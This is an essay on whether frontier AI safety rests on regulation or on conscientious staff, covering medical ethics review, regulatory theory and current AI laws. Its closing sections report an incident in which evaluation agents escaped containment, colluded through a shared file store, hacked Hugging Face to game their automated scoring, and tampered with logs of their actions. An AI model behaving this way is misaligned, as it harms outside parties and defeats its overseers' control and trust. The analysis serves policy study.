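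A company could instead pay people for the hazards they find, as many software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws. If an hour's search has a 1% chance of finding a serious hazard, a reward of just over 500 will make an employee with a v of zero prefer searching to checking, and just over 300 is enough for one with a v of 2. A reward can therefore replace concern for safety in the person who searches, although concern makes her cheaper to employ. Someone then has to decide which findings are serious and pay for them, even when that means postponing a launch. If that person cares only about the launch, he will find reasons to pay very little. The company could hand the decision to an outside body, but that body also needs reasons to judge honestly. Madison's method of giving officials an interest in checking one another is probably the best available way to provide them.

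### Conscience and review in medicine

Doctors argued about the same question in the 1960s. In *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966), Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 experiments in which researchers had endangered their subjects, often without telling them of the risk. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients. In another, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children in an institution for the mentally disabled. Beecher wanted researchers to seek informed consent, but he knew that patients often agree to whatever their doctor suggests. He thought an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator was a "more reliable safeguard".

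Beecher's examples are a problem for this view. They came from leading medical schools and hospitals, where the profession had been relying on investigators to be conscientious. Beecher could answer that those men were not conscientious enough, but the patients could not have known that beforehand.

American policy instead relied on review committees, which the Public Health Service began to require in 1966 for the research it funded. In 1972 the press revealed that the Service itself had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932, and had left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard treatment. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions that receive federal money for research on human subjects to have review boards.

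The Tuskegee study is usually described as a failure of professional conscience, and it largely was, since many doctors had known about it for decades. But review failed too. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, began objecting to the study in 1966. A panel of experts reviewed it in 1969 and let it continue, and it ended only after Buxtun took the story to a journalist. A board with independent members would probably have stopped the study, but until such a board existed, the men in it depended on a single employee who kept objecting.

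Review boards mostly examine a researcher's plan and seldom watch the experiment itself. If a patient reacts in a way that nobody predicted, the researcher at the bedside still has to notice and decide whether to stop. The reform meant that the decision to begin an experiment no longer rested on the researcher's conscience, but much of the conduct of the experiment still did. If AI developers similarly submitted their launches to outside approval, their staff's concern for safety would matter less to the launch decision, but about as much as before during the months of training and internal use that precede it.

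### Cohen's argument against Rawls

Political philosophers have debated more generally whether good institutions are enough. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off people in society as much as possible. He applied this principle to society's main institutions, such as its tax system and property laws. People could take whatever job paid them best within those institutions.

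G. A. Cohen objected to Rawls's principle in a series of works ending with *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Suppose a surgeon will do extra operations, which would help the poor, only for very high pay. Rawls's principle seems to permit the high pay, because the poor would be worse off without it. But the pay is necessary only because the surgeon refuses to work for less. Cohen argued that if she accepted the principle, she would not demand so much. He concluded that a just society needs both just laws and an ethos, a set of attitudes that guide people's everyday choices.

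Cohen compared the surgeon to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The reasoning may be sound, but the kidnapper himself makes the second premise true. A frontier developer is in a similar position when it warns a legislature that it will move abroad if the law requires a month of testing. The legislature may have to take the threat into account, but the developer cannot offer it as an independent reason for a weaker law.

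Andrew Williams developed a good Rawlsian reply in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). He argued that principles of justice should be public, meaning that people can tell whether they and others are complying. Anyone can check whether the surgeon has paid her taxes, but it is hard to check whether she has demanded more than a fair-minded surgeon would, and she may not know herself. Cohen answered that an ethos can guide people without being exact. In Britain during the Second World War, people expected one another to do their bit for the war effort, although nobody could have said exactly how much that was.

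Williams's reply is especially strong for AI, because a regulator cannot enforce an ethos it cannot observe. But Rawls did not think that institutions could work for people with no moral motivation. He assumed that the citizens of a just society would have a sense of justice and would usually comply with fair rules even when they could gain by breaking them. He and Cohen disagree about how much more justice requires of people's motives.

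Cohen's argument is also of limited use in the dispute over AI, because he was asking what makes a society just, and people's attitudes are plausibly part of the answer. Safety depends on what happens. If two companies find and fix the same faults, their models are equally safe, even if one company's staff acted out of concern and the other's wanted a bonus. Motives therefore matter to AI safety only through their effects on conduct, and anyone who says they are necessary has to show that no fine, bonus or review would produce the same conduct.

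### How many people have to care

The argument from unforeseen hazards implies only that some of the staff must care about safety. For each new hazard, at least one person who comes across it must want to pursue it. The colleague who runs the listed tests doesn't need that motivation, because her manager can see whether she has run them.

How many such people a company needs depends on how many of its staff see each problem. If one employee in ten would pursue an odd test result and report it if it looked dangerous, the chance that somebody does is 10% when only one engineer sees it and about 88% when 20 people do. A company can therefore make up for a shortage of concerned staff by circulating odd results, at least if the people who see them do not all assume that someone else will act. If half of the concerned staff resign and the company replaces them with people who would not pursue the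 result, the chance with 20 observers falls to 64%.

Someone must also be willing to act on the report. OpenAI's testers said that the sycophantic update felt slightly off, and the people who approved the launch went ahead anyway. But if an executive ignores a written warning and people are hurt, a court can see what she knew and when, which would be harder to establish for an engineer who alone knew of the problem. Fear of going to court may be enough to make her postpone the launch even if she doesn't care about safety, but somebody below her must first have cared enough to write the warning.

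## The case that rules and motives depend on each other

People who hold the third view in the dispute think rules achieve little unless some staff share the rules' aims. They also think those staff can do little without rules that protect them and restrain their company's rivals. They think most safety decisions depend on both rules and motivated staff. For example, an executive who postpones a launch for fear of legal action does so because of both the law and the employee who wrote the warning.

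### How developers react to a rule

Baum made an early version of this argument in 2017, when he thought people in the AI field cared mainly about building more capable systems. Most proposals for changing this were extrinsic measures, such as government regulations and institutional policies. He noted that such measures are generally based on the assumption that developers do not want to choose beneficial designs, since the measures would otherwise be unnecessary. They therefore include ways to check compliance and punish breaches.

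That assumption is a little too strong. The two selfish firms in the earlier example would have welcomed a fine that made them both careful. A law can help developers who want to be safe, because it also binds rivals who don't.

Baum's main point, that developers' reactions can decide whether a measure succeeds, still holds after this correction. A measure they approve of may need very little enforcement. His example is the law that dog owners must clean up after their dogs, which generally works although the authorities rarely enforce it. A measure that people resent may do less good or even backfire. Baum mentions a common belief that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, because it would become a protest against the government's repression of free speech.

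Neither example fits AI very well. A dog owner may clean up only because his neighbours can see him, but outsiders cannot see an AI company skip a test. The United States has tried something close to the flag-burning ban. When the federal Flag Protection Act took effect in October 1989, protesters burned flags in Seattle and on the steps of the Capitol to defy it, and the Supreme Court struck the law down the next year. So a ban can provoke the act it forbids, at least for a while. But those protesters wanted publicity, and a company that defied a safety law would want to keep it secret.

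A developer is more likely to react by doing the least it can to comply. If a law required the test requests in the engineer's case, a team that saw the test as paperwork would run only those requests, while a team that accepted its purpose might also try rewording a few. Both teams would comply, so heavier fines for skipping the test would not make the first team act like the second.

Baum concluded that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones. He suggested using social norms, respected messengers and stigma, and framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to developers. Framing also matters when legislators present a law. Engineers may welcome a duty to report odd results if legislators describe it as protection from managers who rush the work, but may resent the same duty if legislators present it while criticizing labs as reckless.

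He argued largely by analogy with environmental protection and other fields because, he said, there had been little research on promoting beneficial AI. The cases make it plausible that reactions matter, but a legislator cannot use them to judge how much reactions matter to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Any regulator who takes Baum's point seriously faces a practical problem, because she cannot tell which of the firms she oversees are willing to be safe and which are not. She may antagonise the willing firms if she treats them all as suspects, but the unwilling ones will do as they like if she trusts them all.

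The best-known solution is in *Responsive regulation*, by the legal scholar Ayres and the criminologist Braithwaite (1992). Their regulator starts with persuasion. If a firm does not respond, she sends a warning, then imposes a civil fine, and may finally bring criminal charges or revoke the firm's licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. In a summary on his website, also titled *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite explains that firms cooperate at the base partly because they know the regulator can impose the penalties higher up.

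The regulator must also be willing to ease enforcement once a firm cooperates. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, recommended this approach for taxpayers. She wanted officials to explain their disapproval, listen to objections and remain respectful, but to increase the sanctions if the taxpayer made no genuine effort. A regulator that treats firms this way can distinguish them by how they respond and does not have to guess their motives in advance.

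Persuasion also saves inspectors time. Suppose 100 firms have each broken a rule, and 80 of them would fix the problem if asked. Suppose also that asking a firm takes an inspector one day and penalising it takes ten. Penalising every firm would take 1,000 days. Asking all of them first and then penalising the 20 that refuse would take 300, leaving the inspector 700 days to look for other breaches.

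The drawback is that an unwilling firm can pose as a willing one until it receives its first warning. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, a firm that keeps breaking the rule will have committed ten breaches, on average, by its first warning and 20 by its first penalty. That many breaches may be acceptable in return for the willing firms' cooperation if each does only minor harm, but it is far too many if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. However, Braithwaite describes starting with mild measures only as a presumption, so a regulator could send a friendly letter about a late report and still order a developer to stop at once if it had run dangerous tests without isolating the model.

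This approach suits frontier developers in one respect, because there are so few that a regulator would deal with each one repeatedly. It is less clear that the regulator could use the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. A government that relies on a developer's models, or wants it to beat foreign rivals, will hesitate to shut it down. If the developer knows this, the threat of a shutdown will not make it more cooperative.

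In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gave a deeper argument for starting with the willing. He contrasted designing institutions for compliers with designing them for deviants, which follows Hume's maxim about knaves and sets penalties that would control the worst of them. Pettit thought the second approach misdescribes how most people decide. They usually do what their job or a shared norm calls for, and calculate their own advantage only when something alerts them that it is at stake. Harsh penalties and constant suspicion can alert them, so an employee who used to consider whether a test was good enough may focus instead on whether anyone could prove it inadequate.

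Pettit's alternative begins with screening, which means choosing suitable people for sensitive posts and giving them better options. An AI company could, for example, bar anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date from approving the launch, and give testers a direct line to the board. The alternative then adds sanctions, such as colleagues' good or bad opinion, that support a conscientious person's reasons for acting well. It keeps severe penalties in reserve for the few people who respond to nothing else.

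Hume could answer that nobody knows how few knaves there are. The people who reach the top of a very valuable company are not a random sample of the population, and one knave in the right post may be enough to do serious harm. Pettit's reserve penalties are meant for such a person, but they work only if somebody catches him. Whether harsh penalties make conscientious people more calculating is an empirical question, and experiments on crowding out address it more directly than Pettit did.

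### Promises without penalties

Ayres, Braithwaite and Pettit all kept severe penalties in reserve, but the American chemical industry tried to do without them. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

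Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. A member of the association's board called the system a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

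There were still reasons to hope it would work. Executives of lagging companies might feel ashamed in front of their peers, members could teach one another how to pollute less, and the codes might gradually change what managers valued. Several of these mechanisms resemble Baum's intrinsic measures.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme with 1987–1996 data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each facility's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then measured how far those releases were above or below the level they estimated was normal for a facility of its size and line of business. About 130 firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Most were large, and together they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

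Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the members' rate of improvement did not increase.

King and Lenox were cautious in interpreting this result. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, and weaker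 evidence that it slowed them down.

The programme's failure is even weaker evidence about people who already care about safety. King and Lenox pointed out that the industry created the programme because its reputation was in danger, and that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. The programme tried and failed to build shared values among companies that had joined for mixed reasons, some of them probably to shield themselves from criticism.

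King and Lenox compared the programme with one in the nuclear power industry, whose association had twice given the government regulator its own assessment of a plant. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each firm. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

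The chemical industry said it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

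Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reached a similar conclusion about AI by studying disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They recommended many of the habits associated with a good safety culture: employing critics, keeping records that let investigators trace decisions, and treating near misses as information. But they argued that these habits rest on voluntary commitments, which pressure for speed and growth routinely undermines. The commitments hold only if something penalizes ignoring a known hazard and protects the people who report it. Regulation can do this, as can protected reporting schemes like those in aviation and medicine.

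Kroll and colleagues accepted that a company can sometimes bind itself. Large internet companies, for example, use a practice called site reliability engineering to keep their services running. A team might promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which permits about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the team stops launching new features. Managers can overrule the team, but they have to explain why afterwards. The arrangement works because outages damage a reputation that the company values in the long run. Kroll and colleagues thought that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests in both the short and the long run, the constraint has to come from outside the firm.

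Their paper also illustrates how rules depend on motives. A regulator could require every developer to appoint an official critic for each launch. But Kroll and colleagues cite experiments by Charlan Nemeth and others in which a devil's advocate had little effect on a group if the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a procedure. So a rule can create the post, but the company still needs someone to fill it who means what she says. She also needs some power, because managers can overrule sincere critics, as they did when engineers warned repeatedly against launching Challenger in the cold.

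Kroll and colleagues drew mostly on organisations that had suffered disasters. Many organisations are rushed and dislike bad news, and most of them never have a famous accident, so these cases cannot show how much either trait raises the risk. The researchers also focus on harm from AI systems in use and explicitly reject the framing of AI as an existential risk, although their argument about incentives would apply to larger dangers too.

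### What this view predicts

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that rules and motives both matter, so repeating the point does not settle much. It can also become an excuse, because after any accident someone can blame the staff if the company was well regulated, or the law if the company was conscientious.

The view is more definite if it predicts how the same rule will work in different firms. For example, a law might require two developers, one with a careful culture and one with an indifferent culture, to spend a week testing before each launch. The table shows how many additional serious faults each should find because of the law, depending on which view is right.

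| | Indifferent firm | Careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Good institutions are enough** | Many more, since it now has to test | Few more, since it tested anyway |
| **Motivated staff are enough** | Few more | Few more, since staff found most faults without the law |
| **Each depends on the other** | Few more, since staff run the listed tests and stop | Many more, since staff finally have a week to search |

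If the law raises the share of faults found from 10% to 20% at the indifferent firm and from 30% to 70% at the careful one, the gain is four times as large at the careful firm (40 percentage points rather than 10). If rules and motives helped independently, we would expect the two gains to be roughly equal.

A fair study of the dependence view has to measure the faults that the required tests would miss, which are harder to count than whether firms ran the tests. If researchers count only whether firms ran them, the law will seem to have its largest effect on the indifferent firm, which ran none before.

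Some of the best evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied facilities that had committed to police themselves in this way. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that after making this commitment, the facilities had on average fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The researchers found strong evidence of this improvement at facilities with clean records and none at those with more problematic ones.

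That contrast alone could mislead, because a real effect can go undetected in a smaller or more varied group. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, made a more direct comparison, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's better motives but cannot replace enforcement.

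These results fit the view that rules and motives depend on each other. The same programme had more effect at firms that had behaved well before, and even willing firms did better under supervision. The results also point to a risk in reducing scrutiny of facilities that promise to police themselves, as the earlier study found the agency did, because supervision helps firms keep such promises.

The evidence does not yet establish this view. A plant's compliance record is an imperfect measure of its culture, since a plant with old equipment and little money may break its promises however much its managers care. Facilities also chose whether to join, and those that joined only under threat may have been the least willing to begin with. Because the programme was voluntary, its results may be a poor guide to the effects of a law that binds everyone. Studies that randomise inspections avoid the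 self-selection problem, but they would have to compare firms with different cultures to test this prediction.

There are too few frontier AI companies to show with much confidence that a law works better where the culture is already careful. Suppose researchers rated the cultures of six frontier developers before a law took effect, called three of them careful, and later found that the law had done the most good at exactly those three. Even if culture made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The researchers would also have to publish their ratings in advance, because otherwise they might judge a company's culture careful after seeing how well it behaved.

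## What current AI law can check and what it leaves to staff

What the law already requires, and who checks, partly determines how much a developer's safety depends on its staff. A European law and a Californian law already apply to frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The heads of six technology companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The table draws mainly on a summary of the four laws by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models.

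| Instrument | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and its Code of Practice** | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents; under the Code, also submit a safety framework and model reports | European AI Office; under the Code, outside evaluators for most new models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
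| **California SB 53** | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | As in California, but with registration, a more detailed framework and 72 hours to report incidents | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
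| **Illinois SB 315** | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly independent audit | Auditor hired by the developer; state emergency agency and Attorney General | Similar to California's | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| **White House accord** | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | The auditors | None | Signed September 2026 |

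The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the European Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies.

The penalties in California and Europe differ far more than the duties. The week's delay in the earlier example cost $2 million. California's bill once had a maximum fine of $10 million, but amendments cut it to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A company that cared only about money would rather pay that fine once than wait a week, even if it were certain to get caught. The European maximum for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, so waiting would be cheaper if the chance of detection were above one in 300. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a public violation also harms a company's reputation.

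The state laws mostly require developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois will also require an auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the findings. But METR points out that the audit is procedural. The auditor checks whether the developer published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

The European Code comes closer to checking safety itself. A developer must explain to the AI Office why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and should normally bring in outside evaluators. The Code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards. The Code does not require outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

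### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would go further than the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the audits, the first time it has supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

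The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that developers would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations but could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. An executive order of 2 June already provides for similar reviews, but only for developers that volunteer.

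Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. The thresholds for casualties and damage would be the same as in California's law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also reports that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would therefore tighten supervision in some ways but could loosen it in others, depending on what the states would otherwise have done.

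None of these bills is close to becoming law. Those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators to pass one. To override a veto by President Trump, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

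Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would replace only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes.

### What staff still decide

No law in the table specifies what the engineer should do about her three odd answers. Staff at frontier developers make many such decisions, and outsiders are much more likely to notice some careless ones than others.

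Staff choose which hazards to test for. California's law covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that evade control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes, such as murder and extortion, that a model commits autonomously. The European Code has a similar list that includes harmful manipulation. An outsider who reads a developer's framework can easily see whether it omits a listed hazard. Gaps within a category are much harder to see, because a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, in many ways, and nobody will notice that a test is missing for a hazard they haven't thought of.

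Staff also decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no success, and can then truthfully report none. If they try 200 times, that chance falls below 2%. Testing with too few attempts can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and a summary that omits the number of attempts hides the problem. An outside evaluator can detect it by rerunning the test with more attempts, but needs access and computing power. The European Code recommends giving evaluators both. The state laws require only that developers publish a summary of their assessments, including how far outsiders took part.

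Carelessness in reading an ambiguous result is probably the hardest to detect. If the engineer writes "three anomalous answers, probably noise", the note looks the same whether she spent a week or a minute investigating them. A later reader could ask what she checked, but would need a reason to pick that line out of thousands. If she writes nothing, the only record is the model's raw answers, if the company keeps them.

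Outsiders can dispute whether an event counts as a reportable incident once they know what happened, and they usually will know if someone outside the company is hurt. Otherwise, the company itself decides whether it has to report the event, and outsiders may learn of it only if an employee tells them. The laws protect some employees who do this.

Staff also have to write the safety case or an equivalent document. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the Code lets developers define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. A competent reader can find a weak argument in such a document, or a criterion that no model could fail, but needs the underlying data to tell whether the writer left out an unfavorable result. California prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but amendments exempted statements that are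 reasonable and made in good faith. A writer who never looked for contrary evidence may still be acting in good faith.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these decisions are harder to check when a model never leaves the company. Customers, researchers and journalists, who find many of the faults in public models, never see internal ones. Developers also tend to give internal models fewer safeguards and more privileges, such as permission to change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper examined how the European, Californian and New York laws and a proposed federal law treat internal models, and found three kinds of gaps.

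Current law is unclear about which internal uses of a model it covers. California and New York require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it releases a frontier model or decides to "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Letting ten employees try a model for an afternoon presumably doesn't count and having it write most of the company's code presumably does, but the developer decides the cases in between. Under the EU AI Act, the main duties begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper make a plausible but untested argument that this includes most internal use, because the Act treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even for its own use.

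The second problem is timing. A developer can change an internal model every day, and under both the European and the American laws, the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to matter. If 40 small changes each improve a model's performance at some task by 1%, the model ends up about 49% better, though the developer could honestly call each change immaterial. California's quarterly summaries would cover the improved model, but perhaps not until weeks after staff had begun to rely on it.

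The third gap is in what regulators can find out. California receives summaries without the underlying data and has no independent way to verify them. The European AI Office gets detailed reports on models that developers put on the market, but for models used only internally it gets mainly a general description of the developer's procedures. The proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code and training data, but they would first have to know that the model existed. New York's register will list the large developers but not the models they run internally.

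Kwon and Casper analysed the texts of these laws, not how companies behave under them. Their paper is good evidence that a careless developer could keep a dangerous internal model hidden, but not that any developer has deliberately used gaps in the laws. They also warn that too broad a law could burden ordinary research, since the same model may be doing useful work and undergoing tests on the same day.

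### Precise rules or broad principles

A legislature could try to close these gaps by writing more precise rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with broad principles. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities by a set protocol, while a principle might require only that models be safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they encourage box-ticking and adapt less well to new dangers as they go out of date.

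Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles and adding rules as safety practices mature. In the meantime, they wanted regulators and third parties to closely watch how developers apply the principles, and governments to urgently build up their own expertise. They said this advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public's. They accepted that more rules might be better if some of the assumptions were wrong.

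The advice depends heavily on close oversight, because a broad principle lets unwatched developers decide what "safe" means, which is a problem if their incentives differ from the public's. So far, the American state laws have adopted the flexibility the advice recommends but only a little of the oversight. They also give developers a reason to be vague. A developer that promises 200 attempts at each dangerous task in its framework risks a fine if its testers make only 150, while one that promises "appropriate testing" risks very little. New York's requirement for more detail should reduce this problem but will not remove it.

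Precise rules help most with decisions that staff can make in advance, such as when to halt a test, and less with decisions that depend on noticing something new. The attack on Hugging Face involved both kinds of decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products to reveal the models' full abilities. It also allowed some of the models far more computation than its customers get, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. These choices made the test more thorough, but they also made weak containment more dangerous. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July,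 with the research model doing most of the damage.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff found evidence on 20 July that the company's agents were responsible, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

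A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, but some of its staff had known about the underlying problem for much longer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages in a shared file store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the file store. They took it offline and tightened access, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet grasp the significance of the messages.

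OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports the company's admission that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

Staff noticed the danger about six weeks before the attack, so the problem was not only a lack of vigilance. Either the warning did not reach people who could stop the tests, or it did and they thought the risk acceptable. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the on-call staff were careless or made a reasonable judgement based on what they knew.

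A simple rule might have made that judgement unnecessary. It would require staff to halt any run in which agents reach the internet without permission, and to restart it only after someone senior has found out why. A regulator could have written this rule beforehand, because the test environment was meant partly to keep agents off the internet. The incident is therefore a fairly good argument for better rules, but also for staff who care about safety, because such a rule works only if whoever sees the breach reports it.

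### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the automated scoring worked so that the agents could fool it. Early accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the test answers, but hiding those answers more carefully would not have removed the motive.

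They did not examine the decisions of OpenAI's staff. They focused on 7 to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a recurrence. Nearly everything the public knows about the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrassed it, but no outsider has confirmed that its account is complete. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents.

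METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

### Whether any law would have helped

No AI law in force in July would have prevented the attack, and none clearly required OpenAI to report it. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local.

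Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so California's law could cover the attack only under its clause on models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI. The clause also requires that the test was not designed to make the agents do so, and they thought it was not. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

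Both judgements were made before 26 August, when the outside investigators reported that agents had tampered with records of their own actions. The tampering strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, although they seem to have been trying to fool the scoring system rather than people. It adds less evidence of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied if the incident fell outside it. California's quarterly summaries might have included the warning in May, but only if OpenAI had thought it important enough.

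It is less clear whether the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covered a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. The Next Web doubts that it did, but under Kwon and Casper's reading it might have. Either way, the AI Office could not enforce the Act until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

General law did more afterwards. Hacking was already illegal, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told it to preserve documents. But investigators knew whom to pursue because OpenAI had identified the agents as its own.

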